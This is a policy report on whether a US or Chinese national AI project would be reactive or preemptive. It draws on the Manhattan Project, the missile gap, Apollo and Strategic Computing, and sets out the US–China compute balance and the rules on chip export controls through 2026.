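# National AI projects and the US–China balance of compute: who would be reacting to whom, and which labs hold the chips

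## What the two questions ask

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, develop the world's most capable AI systems. Each buys or rents its own computer chips, hires its own researchers and decides what to build. Some American officials and analysts want the government to draw this work together, usually citing China as the reason. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites that recommendation and plans for the possibility that Washington follows it, without endorsing the idea.

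The first question is whether a state that starts a national AI project would be reacting to a lead its rival already has or acting early to keep the rival from getting one. The second is how many chips and researchers each country has, and which labs have them.

The two questions are linked because a government that says it is reacting to a rival is partly making a claim about that rival. Suppose the White House merged the American labs next year and gave a Chinese lead as its reason. If officials sincerely believed in that lead, the programme would be reactive, but only a count of what each side has could settle whether the lead existed. If they instead thought America was ahead and wanted to stay there, the programme would be preemptive, and the count would show how much of a lead they had to protect. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think an American national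 project is too dangerous to attempt. An insufficient lead over China is the first way they list that it could fail, and they treat measuring that lead as an open research problem.

### What a frontier lab does with its chips

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The American labs with the most computing power are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The Chinese labs that come up repeatedly are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Z.ai and the model-building teams inside the internet companies Alibaba and ByteDance.

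An AI model is a very long list of numbers. To train it, a lab runs text and other data through it and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve its predictions. Running the model to compute a reply to a user's request is called inference. Both training and inference require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is called a FLOP, and AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of them at the same time. Compute means the computing power available to train, study and run AI models.

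Training the models a lab eventually releases uses less than half of its development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the training runs behind their released models. Those final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went on smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations performed than of spending, because experiments keep chips less busy.

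Serving users takes another large share of a lab's compute. The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who has which chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and development and half for inference. If a government told such a lab to stop serving the public, the lab could roughly double its research compute, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for that compute.

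This report counts chips rather than papers or patents partly because AI companies spend so much of their money on compute. Epoch AI's figures, gathered from company filings and press reports, put compute at about 70% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 62% of Z.ai's in the first half of that year and 57% of MiniMax's in the first three quarters. Chip production also depends on a few companies, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the chips, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the most advanced machines for etching them. Because the chips pass through so few companies, they leave records that outsiders can use to estimate totals. Governments can also restrict the supply, as the United States has done since 2022 with its export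 controls on AI chips for China.

Economists at the Federal Reserve (2025) call compute "the clearest measure of a country's ability to develop and deploy AI". Compute is easier to measure than other inputs, but the claim overstates how much it reveals about ability, because somebody has to choose the experiments. If most development spending goes on finding out what works, then much of a lab's advantage lies in what its researchers have learned, and researchers can resign, emigrate or refuse to work for a ministry. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that a lab nationalised by Beijing could fall behind if it lost its best people, even with privileged access to the state's chips. This is why researchers are often counted alongside chips, although they are harder to count and there is no common unit for them.

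### One unit for unlike chips

A bare count of chips would mislead, since a new one may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022:

H100e = number of chips × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100)

Rated speed here is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second in the chip's specification. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the computational performance of Huawei's Ascend 910B at about a third of the H100's, so 300,000 of them equal roughly 100,000 H100e.

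The formula uses only a chip's rated speed, but a chip's usefulness also depends heavily on other specifications, such as memory and networking. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 141 gigabytes for the H200, read at 4.8 terabytes a second, against 80 gigabytes at 3.35 for the H100. Both chips count as one H100e, although the H200 is better at holding many long conversations at once. Networking matters because a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, also counts as one H100e because it matches the H100's rated speed, but Denain and Wu point out that its links to other chips are slower. The unit therefore undervalues the H200 and overvalues the H800, so subtracting a fixed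 percentage from a national total would not correct it.

Software also affects how much training a lab gets from its chips. No lab reaches the rated speed. Denain and Wu assume that the main phase of training, on H800s, achieves between 15% and 35% of it. A team at the top of that range gets more than twice as much training from the same H100e as a team at the bottom. A lab that moves to an unfamiliar make of chip may have to rewrite and retune much of its code before it gets near the top.

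These omissions are growing more serious. Epoch AI has built a second index that adds memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while rated compute grew only 2.6-fold. The H100e is still used because it requires only a count of chips and a specification. Even the count is often missing because labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI infers many of its totals from electricity use and spending, with wide margins of error.

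### From subsidy to a single project

A national AI project is a programme in which a state brings frontier AI development, now spread over several labs, under one direction. That direction can be loose or tight, and the word "nationalisation" doesn't distinguish the two. Under an American executive order of June 2026, labs can volunteer to let the government examine a new model up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review essay describes this as state access without formal state control. The order doesn't let officials direct the labs, so it does not create a national project, though it could be a step towards one.

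The loosest form that qualifies is coordination backed by subsidy. The state sets common goals and pays for part of the work through contracts, shared research programmes or cheap computing time, while the companies still own their chips. The Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's AI-for-science programme, is close to this form.

The government could go further by making contracts compulsory. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and gives some control over how scarce materials and services are distributed. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that these two powers together might let a government project take so much compute that no private lab could train a frontier model, even if no company formally changed ownership. Whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts is disputed. *Can You Nationalize a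 Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, recounts that in February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service.

The state can also become a shareholder. The Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel with money Congress had voted for semiconductor manufacturing, and in June 2026 the President showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI labs. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts such purchases, to which the companies at least formally agree, with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court found unlawful. A stake gives the state votes and perhaps a board seat, but it doesn't move chips from one lab to another.

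The most centralized form is one merged project, with the labs' staff and computing power under a single management. It is the only form that automatically involves pooling, which means making several labs' chips available to one project. Observers also find it the hardest form to imagine in practice. *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the US government would take outright ownership only as a last resort, because the companies are enormous, their AI labs are entangled with the rest of their business, and policymakers credit private competition with the American lead. Barnett and Scher think the government is likely to pursue a national project, but they disagree with the essay less than it seems. Their term also covers a government that champions one developer, and they allow for softer versions.

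The Chinese government can already influence AI labs through model registration, procurement, security reviews and the allocation of state-funded computing, an arrangement the Cairo Review essay calls "state steering". Beijing can make a private lab behave like a national asset without buying or merging any companies. An outside observer waiting for the formal announcement of a Chinese national project may therefore never see one, or may mistake ordinary industrial policy for such a project.

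### Three kinds of lead

Saying that a country is ahead in AI is vague unless we specify whether it leads in inputs, models or use. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) made the same division, introducing separate indices for infrastructure, frontier models and use.

The United States is far ahead of China in inputs, but the size of its lead depends on the input. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), reporting on Microsoft's work, gives data-centre capacity of 53.7 gigawatts for the United States and 31.9 for China, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. That capacity also serves purposes other than AI, such as storing photographs and processing payrolls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts AI chips alone and estimates that 72% of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in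 China, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

The US lead in models is much smaller than its lead in chips. Microsoft's researchers put China 5.3 months behind in late 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost completely closed. The spending figures suggest a partial explanation for why seven times the chips gives a lead of only a few months. If exploration accounts for most of the cost of a frontier model, a follower who learns what worked can avoid much of that cost. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in company budgets, where a follower should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI, so the evidence from these three companies does not prove the point.

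Use is the most confusing of the three. America is ahead of China, with 26.3% of working-age people using AI tools against 15.4% in the 2025 figures that THE Journal cites, but well behind a number of smaller countries. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the American share had reached 33.0% by the second quarter of 2026, ranking 21st in the world, while the share in the United Arab Emirates was 70.1%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) explains that the company starts from data its own software sends back, then adjusts for the devices people own and for internet access. The adjustment is probably largest in China, where many people reach AI through domestic phone apps.

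Abroad, the answer depends on whether one counts users or revenue. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) found DeepSeek strong in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus and gaining quickly across Africa, with help from Huawei. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

An American official who warns that China is ahead could therefore be right about chatbots in some African countries and wrong about chips. The remedy depends on which of these the official means. Pooling the American labs' chips might extend an American lead in models, but it would do very little to win back a student in Minsk who uses DeepSeek.

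## How to tell a reactive programme from a preemptive one

Since 1939, governments have several times started large technical programmes because of a rival, and later released many papers showing what officials believed at the time. An analyst can use those papers to ask four questions about a programme, in this order.

1. When did the government decide? The best date is usually the one on which it committed serious money or staff, because letters and speeches can come years earlier.
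2. What did the rival have on that date? Evidence that surfaced later counts here, since the aim is to find the actual lead.
3. What did the decision-makers believe the rival had? Later evidence does not count here. Only what they had read, heard or assumed by that date can have moved them.
4. Would the programme have started without the rival?

If the programme would not have started without the rival, there are four possible outcomes.

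| Outcome | What decision-makers believed | What the rival had | Kind of programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to a real lead | The rival is ahead | A lead | Reactive |
| Reaction to a mistaken lead | The rival is ahead | No lead | Reactive |
| Action to keep a lead | We are ahead and the rival is gaining | Usually no lead | Preemptive |
| Action against a rival expected later | Nobody has the technology yet, and the rival may get it first | No working technology, perhaps no programme | Preemptive |

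The kind of programme depends on what the government believes about who is ahead. Better intelligence might therefore prevent a reaction to a lead the rival doesn't have, but it would only confirm the reasoning of a government trying to keep its own lead. If the government would have started the programme without a rival, none of the four labels fits, because the rival served mainly to justify the budget.

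### The fear of a German bomb

American advocates of a national AI project usually cite the Manhattan Project as their model. Energy Secretary Chris Wright echoed the call for a second one in July 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. The original has three plausible starting dates, and whether it counts as reactive or preemptive depends on which one is used. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began from a mistake, dates Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd's letter urging President Roosevelt to act to 2 August 1939, and Roosevelt's approval of an atomic programme to 9 October 1941. The third date is mid-1942, when the work moved from research to production.

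In 1939 nobody had an atomic bomb, but German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd feared that Germany would turn the discovery into a weapon before anyone else. Acting on that fear meant acting against a rival expected later. By 1942 the fear had become a belief that Germany might already be ahead. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence on the German effort. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and might have started sooner. He also wanted the American work to go faster, and the warning helped his case.

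Until 1942 the United States and Germany were in similar positions, so American fear of a German bomb was reasonable. But in June 1942, the month of Compton's memo, the German leadership decided against a crash programme. *Are you really in a race?* lists three reasons: a bomb would take three or four years, too late for the war; arms factories needed the materials and workers; and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. If the Manhattan Project is dated to mid-1942, it was a reaction to a German lead that did not exist.

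The belief that America was in a race with Germany took far more evidence to dispel than to form. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was going nowhere. Its officers could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of industrial construction on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied early in 1944 that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". That February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that America was probably in a race. In June he told some of the same people that the Germans had been "probably ahead of us" at the beginning. He was now putting the race in the past tense, as Wellerstein notes, and using it to justify work already done.

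In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the Alsos mission removed most of the remaining doubt about whether Germany had atomic weapons. The mission was a team of Allied officers and scientists who followed the advancing armies into German laboratories. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, who wrote years later that the mission had found "irrefutable documentary evidence" at Strasbourg that Germany had no such weapons. Goudsmit seems to have grown more certain with time. According to Wellerstein, he wanted further confirmation at the time, and Groves was not convinced until Allied troops had taken the German material and personnel in the spring of 1945.

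The project continued after the race with Germany had plainly ended. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once this was clear, and he may have had other reasons. The bomb changed from a deterrent against Germany into a weapon for use on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had already warned Roosevelt in 1943 that the emphasis would shift if Japan became the target.

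The Soviet bomb, by contrast, was a reaction to a real lead. The Soviet Union had no serious programme during the war either, but after Hiroshima nobody in Moscow could doubt that America was ahead, and Soviet spies had supplied details from inside the Manhattan Project. *Are you really in a race?* credits that espionage for the speed of the Soviet effort, which led to a first test on 29 August 1949. American analysts had expected it to take a decade. Because the lead was real, no later discovery removed the reason for the programme, so the case can't show whether a government would stop after such a discovery. It does show how one country's mistake can give another a sound motive, because the United States raced against a German bomb that did not exist and, by succeeding, gained the lead that the Soviet Union then reacted to.

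It is unclear whether Stalin would have built a bomb if the Americans had not built one first. The essay speculates that without the wartime sprint, nuclear weapons might have arrived perhaps a decade later, after Stalin's death in 1953. That is a bold guess, because physicists in several countries already understood fission.

### Counting Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. The Soviet Union launched the first two artificial satellites soon afterwards. American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority" and might already be a crash programme. CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that estimate. The gap was the lead in missiles ready to fire that the Soviet Union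 supposedly had or would soon have.

The Soviet Union did lead in testing, with its first successful ICBM test coming fifteen months before the American one. But American officials knew very little about deployed Soviet missiles, so their estimates varied. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts each agency had made a year earlier. For mid-1961, the CIA expected 150 Soviet ICBMs on launchers, the Army and Navy 50, and the Air Force 200. For mid-1963, the CIA expected 400, the Army and Navy 200, and the Air Force 700. The Air Force, which would operate the ICBMs that America built in reply, gave the highest forecast for both dates.

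In September 1961, analysts used photographs, intercepted communications and agents' reports to cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied the problem at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded research institute, later gave the true number as four, against about forty American missiles. *Are you really in a race?* attributes his figure to the official estimate of June 1961, which was in fact 50 to 100. By either count, the United States was ahead when its officials learned the truth, and its build-up had been a reaction to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

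American analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build a large ICBM force but wrong to assume that it was doing so. According to the September estimate, Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and to press on with a better design. Another paper from that month, also published by the State Department, adds that they could have deployed considerably more. Counts of AI chips call for the same caution, because they show what a country could train but not what it has chosen to train.

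The missile gap also shows that the fourth question sometimes needs narrowing. The United States tested an ICBM unsuccessfully on 11 June 1957, two months before the Soviet Union tested one successfully, so it would have had ICBMs anyway. Fear of the Soviet programme can explain only how fast the United States built them and how many it built. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that this fear brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by about five years.

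The build-up continued after the gap had vanished. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, signalled in a speech on 21 October 1961 that Washington knew there was no gap, yet by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs. The September estimate had provided a new reason to build them, because it forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and still put Moscow's goal at several hundred. The Air Force's intelligence chief rejected even the new count and held that about 50 launchers were already in service. The estimate's forecast for 1963 proved about right, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* put the operational force at 105 to 120 that October. American planners had begun by trying to close a gap and were now trying to keep a lead, and it is hard to say when their purpose changed.

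### A race chosen because America might win it

The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Eight days later, President Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) whether any space programme promised dramatic results "in which we could win". Johnson replied within another eight days, in *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), that the Soviets were ahead in prestige and had more experience with large rockets. Neither side could yet land a man on the Moon, he wrote, but with a strong effort America could conceivably do so first, by 1966 or 1967. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun called America's chance of landing first "excellent" in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961).

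The Soviet lead in space was real and American officials described it accurately, so Apollo was reactive. It was an unusual reaction because Kennedy chose a goal distant enough for the Soviet head start to count for less, and so opened a contest that the Soviet Union had not yet entered.

Apollo also offers unusually good evidence of what would have happened without the rival. NASA already had plans for a flight around the Moon, but when Kennedy took office he approved no significant extra money for them. According to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, he put off a decision on a lunar programme when he heard it would cost more than $20 billion, then returned to the subject a week later, around the time of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. In November 1962 he told James Webb, the head of NASA, that the Soviet Union had made space "a test of the system" and that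 otherwise the country should not be spending such sums, "because I'm not that interested in space". NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* quotes the exchange from a tape of the meeting. Kennedy seems very unlikely to have gone to the Moon without a rival. It is less clear whether embarrassment over Cuba also pushed him.

By the time of that conversation, American officials had no solid evidence of a Soviet lunar programme, and Moscow had not committed itself to one, but Apollo carried on. Kennedy had proposed a joint mission to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in June 1961, and he repeated the offer at the United Nations in September 1963. That month, on a tape that JFK Library (2011) released, he told Webb that the country had to find a military use for its spending in space, because otherwise "it does look like a stunt". This suggests he thought the race alone no longer justified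 the cost. His death two months later ended any serious prospect of a joint mission, and American astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969.

### Three reasons for one computing programme

In October 1981 Japan's government announced that it would develop a "fifth generation" of computers, able to reason and to converse in ordinary language. Creative Computing (1984) put the public money at about $450 million over a decade and reported that the government expected industry to match or double it. Work began in 1982. Other governments and companies took the announcement as a challenge. *Project START* lists the American research venture MCC, Europe's ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey programme among the responses. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, followed with the Strategic Computing Initiative.

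Japan's motives are uncertain. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, think the wish for machine translation drove much of the project. If they are right, the project falls partly outside the four outcomes, because Japan would have wanted machine translation even without an American competitor. But their book is a history of the American programme, so it is weak evidence about Japan's decisions.

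The American side is well documented. Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, drafted a proposal in September 1982 and justified its cost by competition with Japan. He argued that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology and had already overtaken it in memory chips within a decade. He called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". This suggests he thought the United States still led in AI, so by this document Strategic Computing was preemptive, an attempt to keep that lead. If Kahn had judged the two countries by memory chips instead, the same programme would have looked like a reaction to Japan's existing lead.

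In Kahn's draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the outside threat. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan DARPA issued that October, justifies the programme in its summary by military needs and a technical opportunity, and does not mention Japan. Kahn had first asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years, and the October plan put the first five years at about $600 million. DARPA had changed its main argument twice in thirteen months while asking for much the same amount. It had also put more emphasis on military products. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, believed that Congress would pay for a robot vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a system for managing naval battles more readily than for basic research.

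Kahn had his own reasons for wanting the money. He thought that the lean budgets of the 1970s had starved university computer science, and that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress. To researchers like him, in Roland and Shiman's words, the Japanese project was "both a threat and a lever". It worked as a lever because other people took the threat seriously, including many in Congress who found it more alarming than the Soviet Union. Without the Japanese project, Kahn would probably have proposed something similar, but Congress might well have declined to fund it.

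Japan did not overtake the United States, whose lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. Some of Strategic Computing's own supporters concluded that the Japanese had been heading in the wrong direction even before America responded. DARPA did not cancel the programme for that reason, but let it lapse on 30 June 1993 after spending $1 billion. By then its managers had given up on machine intelligence and turned to building faster computers. Budget cuts and frequent staff changes had altered the programme's course more than news from Japan had.

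### Where the test is hard to apply

The programmes in these cases outlived the fears that had justified them, so a programme's survival isn't evidence that the rival was ever ahead. Taking the estimates at face value is also risky. Compton wanted a faster bomb project, the Air Force would receive the missiles, and Kahn's colleagues would receive the grants. They may all have been honest, but an analyst who asks what a government believed should also ask who supplied the belief and what they stood to gain.

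The hardest question is whether the programme would have started without the rival, but the records allow an indirect answer. Roland and Shiman, who trace Strategic Computing to four converging causes, therefore seem too pessimistic in calling it futile to guess what would have happened without any one of them. One kind of evidence is what the same people did just before the rival moved, such as Kennedy's reluctance to pay for a Moon programme. Another is what happens when a programme's advocates stop citing a rival before the government has committed itself. DARPA replaced Japan with the Soviet Union in its argument and kept asking for about the same money, which suggests that fear of Japan was not why the agency wanted the programme. The Manhattan Project's turn from Germany to Japan is much weaker evidence of this kind, since by then the government had already built most of what it needed.

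Secrecy limits how well these tests can be applied. The transcript of Kennedy's remark about space came out in August 2001, almost 39 years after he made it. The published text of the September 1961 missile estimate still has lines missing. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but they never got full access to its files. An analyst judging a national AI project announced this year would have to rely mostly on speeches, budget requests and leaks. Kennedy's public statements about space were far more confident than what he told Webb in private, so a test based only on his speeches would have missed the best evidence.

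These cases also don't show how often governments misjudge a rival, because *Are you really in a race?* collects mistakes as a warning. In the mid-1950s, for example, American analysts credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union only ever built 93 M-4s, the bomber behind the scare. But the essay also allows that intelligence about rivals is sometimes right, perhaps including Britain's and Germany's knowledge of each other's battleships before 1914. The American forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb was wrong too, but it underestimated Soviet progress.

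Openness by one side does not always help. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. According to *Are you really in a race?*, this was partly why they broke the treaty themselves and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. They were reacting to a lead they wrongly believed the Americans had, but foreign analysts in the 1970s could hardly have classified the programme as reactive or preemptive, because Moscow was hiding it.

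## What the export controls allow

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China down by restricting the AI chips it can buy. In a speech the month before, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The controls are preemptive, because their designers believed America was ahead and wanted to keep it there. They also limit how much compute a Chinese national project could gather, and that limit has changed several times.

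### The chips Nvidia could sell

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two criteria. The first was speed. The Commerce Department multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the numbers it was handling, and set the limit at 4,800. Officials now call this score total processing performance (TPP). An H100 scores about 15,800 and the A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, about 5,000. The second criterion was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and its limit was 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the A100's rate. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the aim was to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, which takes enormous numbers of chips working together.

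Nvidia needed to get under only one of the limits, so it slowed the links of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second without changing the chips' rated computing speed. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. For much of 2023, a Chinese company could lawfully buy a chip with the same rated computing speed as an H100.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link criterion, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also began to divide each chip's score by its area, to stop sellers from replacing one large chip with several small, dense ones. Chips scoring as little as 1,600 now needed a licence if they were dense enough. For a band of weaker chips, most scoring above 2,400, sellers had to notify the government first. The department also extended the ban to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they took delivery.

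Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368. Its rated speed is only 15% of an H100's, but it reads its memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. A chip has to read much of a model from memory to produce each word of a reply, so the H20 is far better at serving users than at training. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

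The largest loosening began in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Under a rule issued in January 2026, officials may approve exports case by case if a chip has a total processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Those limits allow the H200 and a rival chip, AMD's MI325X, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

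| Nvidia chip | Rated speed (H100 = 1) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Could a company in China lawfully buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 600 | Not from October 2022; since January 2026 its speed falls within the range for case-by-case licences |
| A800 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 400 | Until October 2023; since January 2026 as for the A100 |
| H100 | 1 | 3.35 | 900 | Not at first; since January 2026 its speed falls within the range for case-by-case licences |
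| H800 | 1 | 3.35 | 400 | Until October 2023; since January 2026 as for the H100 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 900 | Freely until April 2025, then only under licence |
| H200 | 1 | 4.8 | 900 | Under licence since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1,800 | No |

The January rule has conditions meant to give American buyers priority. Exports to China may not exceed half the volume the seller ships to US customers, and the seller must certify that the exports won't harm American orders. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. The rule includes no test for whether an American buyer is harmed. IFP found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing H200 stock would harm American buyers, who had mostly moved on to Blackwell, but strong evidence that making new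 H200s would. Both chips use the same scarce memory, so producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Since a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200, America would give up about 1.7 times the computing power that China gained.

### Machines, memory and foreign factories

Separate rules cover what a chip factory needs, because China could otherwise respond to controls on finished chips by making its own. China has never received ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, because the Dutch government withheld a licence under American pressure during the first Trump administration. The October 2022 rule extended the restrictions to many American tools, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. ASML can still sell China some of its older immersion machines, which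 use deep ultraviolet light. According to McGuire, these controls are why SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation of production, which Nvidia last used for the A100.

American rules also bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers, so those designers can't get around the limit by using better factories abroad. TSMC nevertheless made many processors that ended up with Huawei, in breach of the rules.

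In December 2024 the Commerce Department added high-bandwidth memory to the export controls. Processors are of little use for AI without this memory, and China has struggled to make its own, so Huawei can be left with finished processors that it can't turn into working chips. The H200 licences weaken this rule somewhat by letting Nvidia ship controlled memory to China inside H200s, although memory makers may not sell the same part to Huawei.

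### Renting what one may not buy

Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could lawfully rent the same chips it could not buy, for example in Malaysia. This was because the Commerce Department had held in a 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, since no goods or software change hands. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Officials wrote the opinion with ordinary cloud services in mind, thirteen years before anyone restricted AI chips.

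Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, and that it also covers chips whose owner starts serving Chinese customers later. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so a lab could still rent enough chips for experiments but not for a training run of even that size. The limit seems to let labs rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but this would be more useful for serving users than for training one large model, which needs closely linked chips.

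Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also includes claims about whether some earlier rentals were lawful, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls within the Commerce Department, presents the change as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Its statement also describes the United States as the global leader in the field. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule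 Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Sullivan had also cited the need to keep America's lead in his speech four years earlier, under a president of the other party.

### The position in December 2026

Washington has approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing decides how many chips may enter China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries that Beijing approved case by case came in August, for ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

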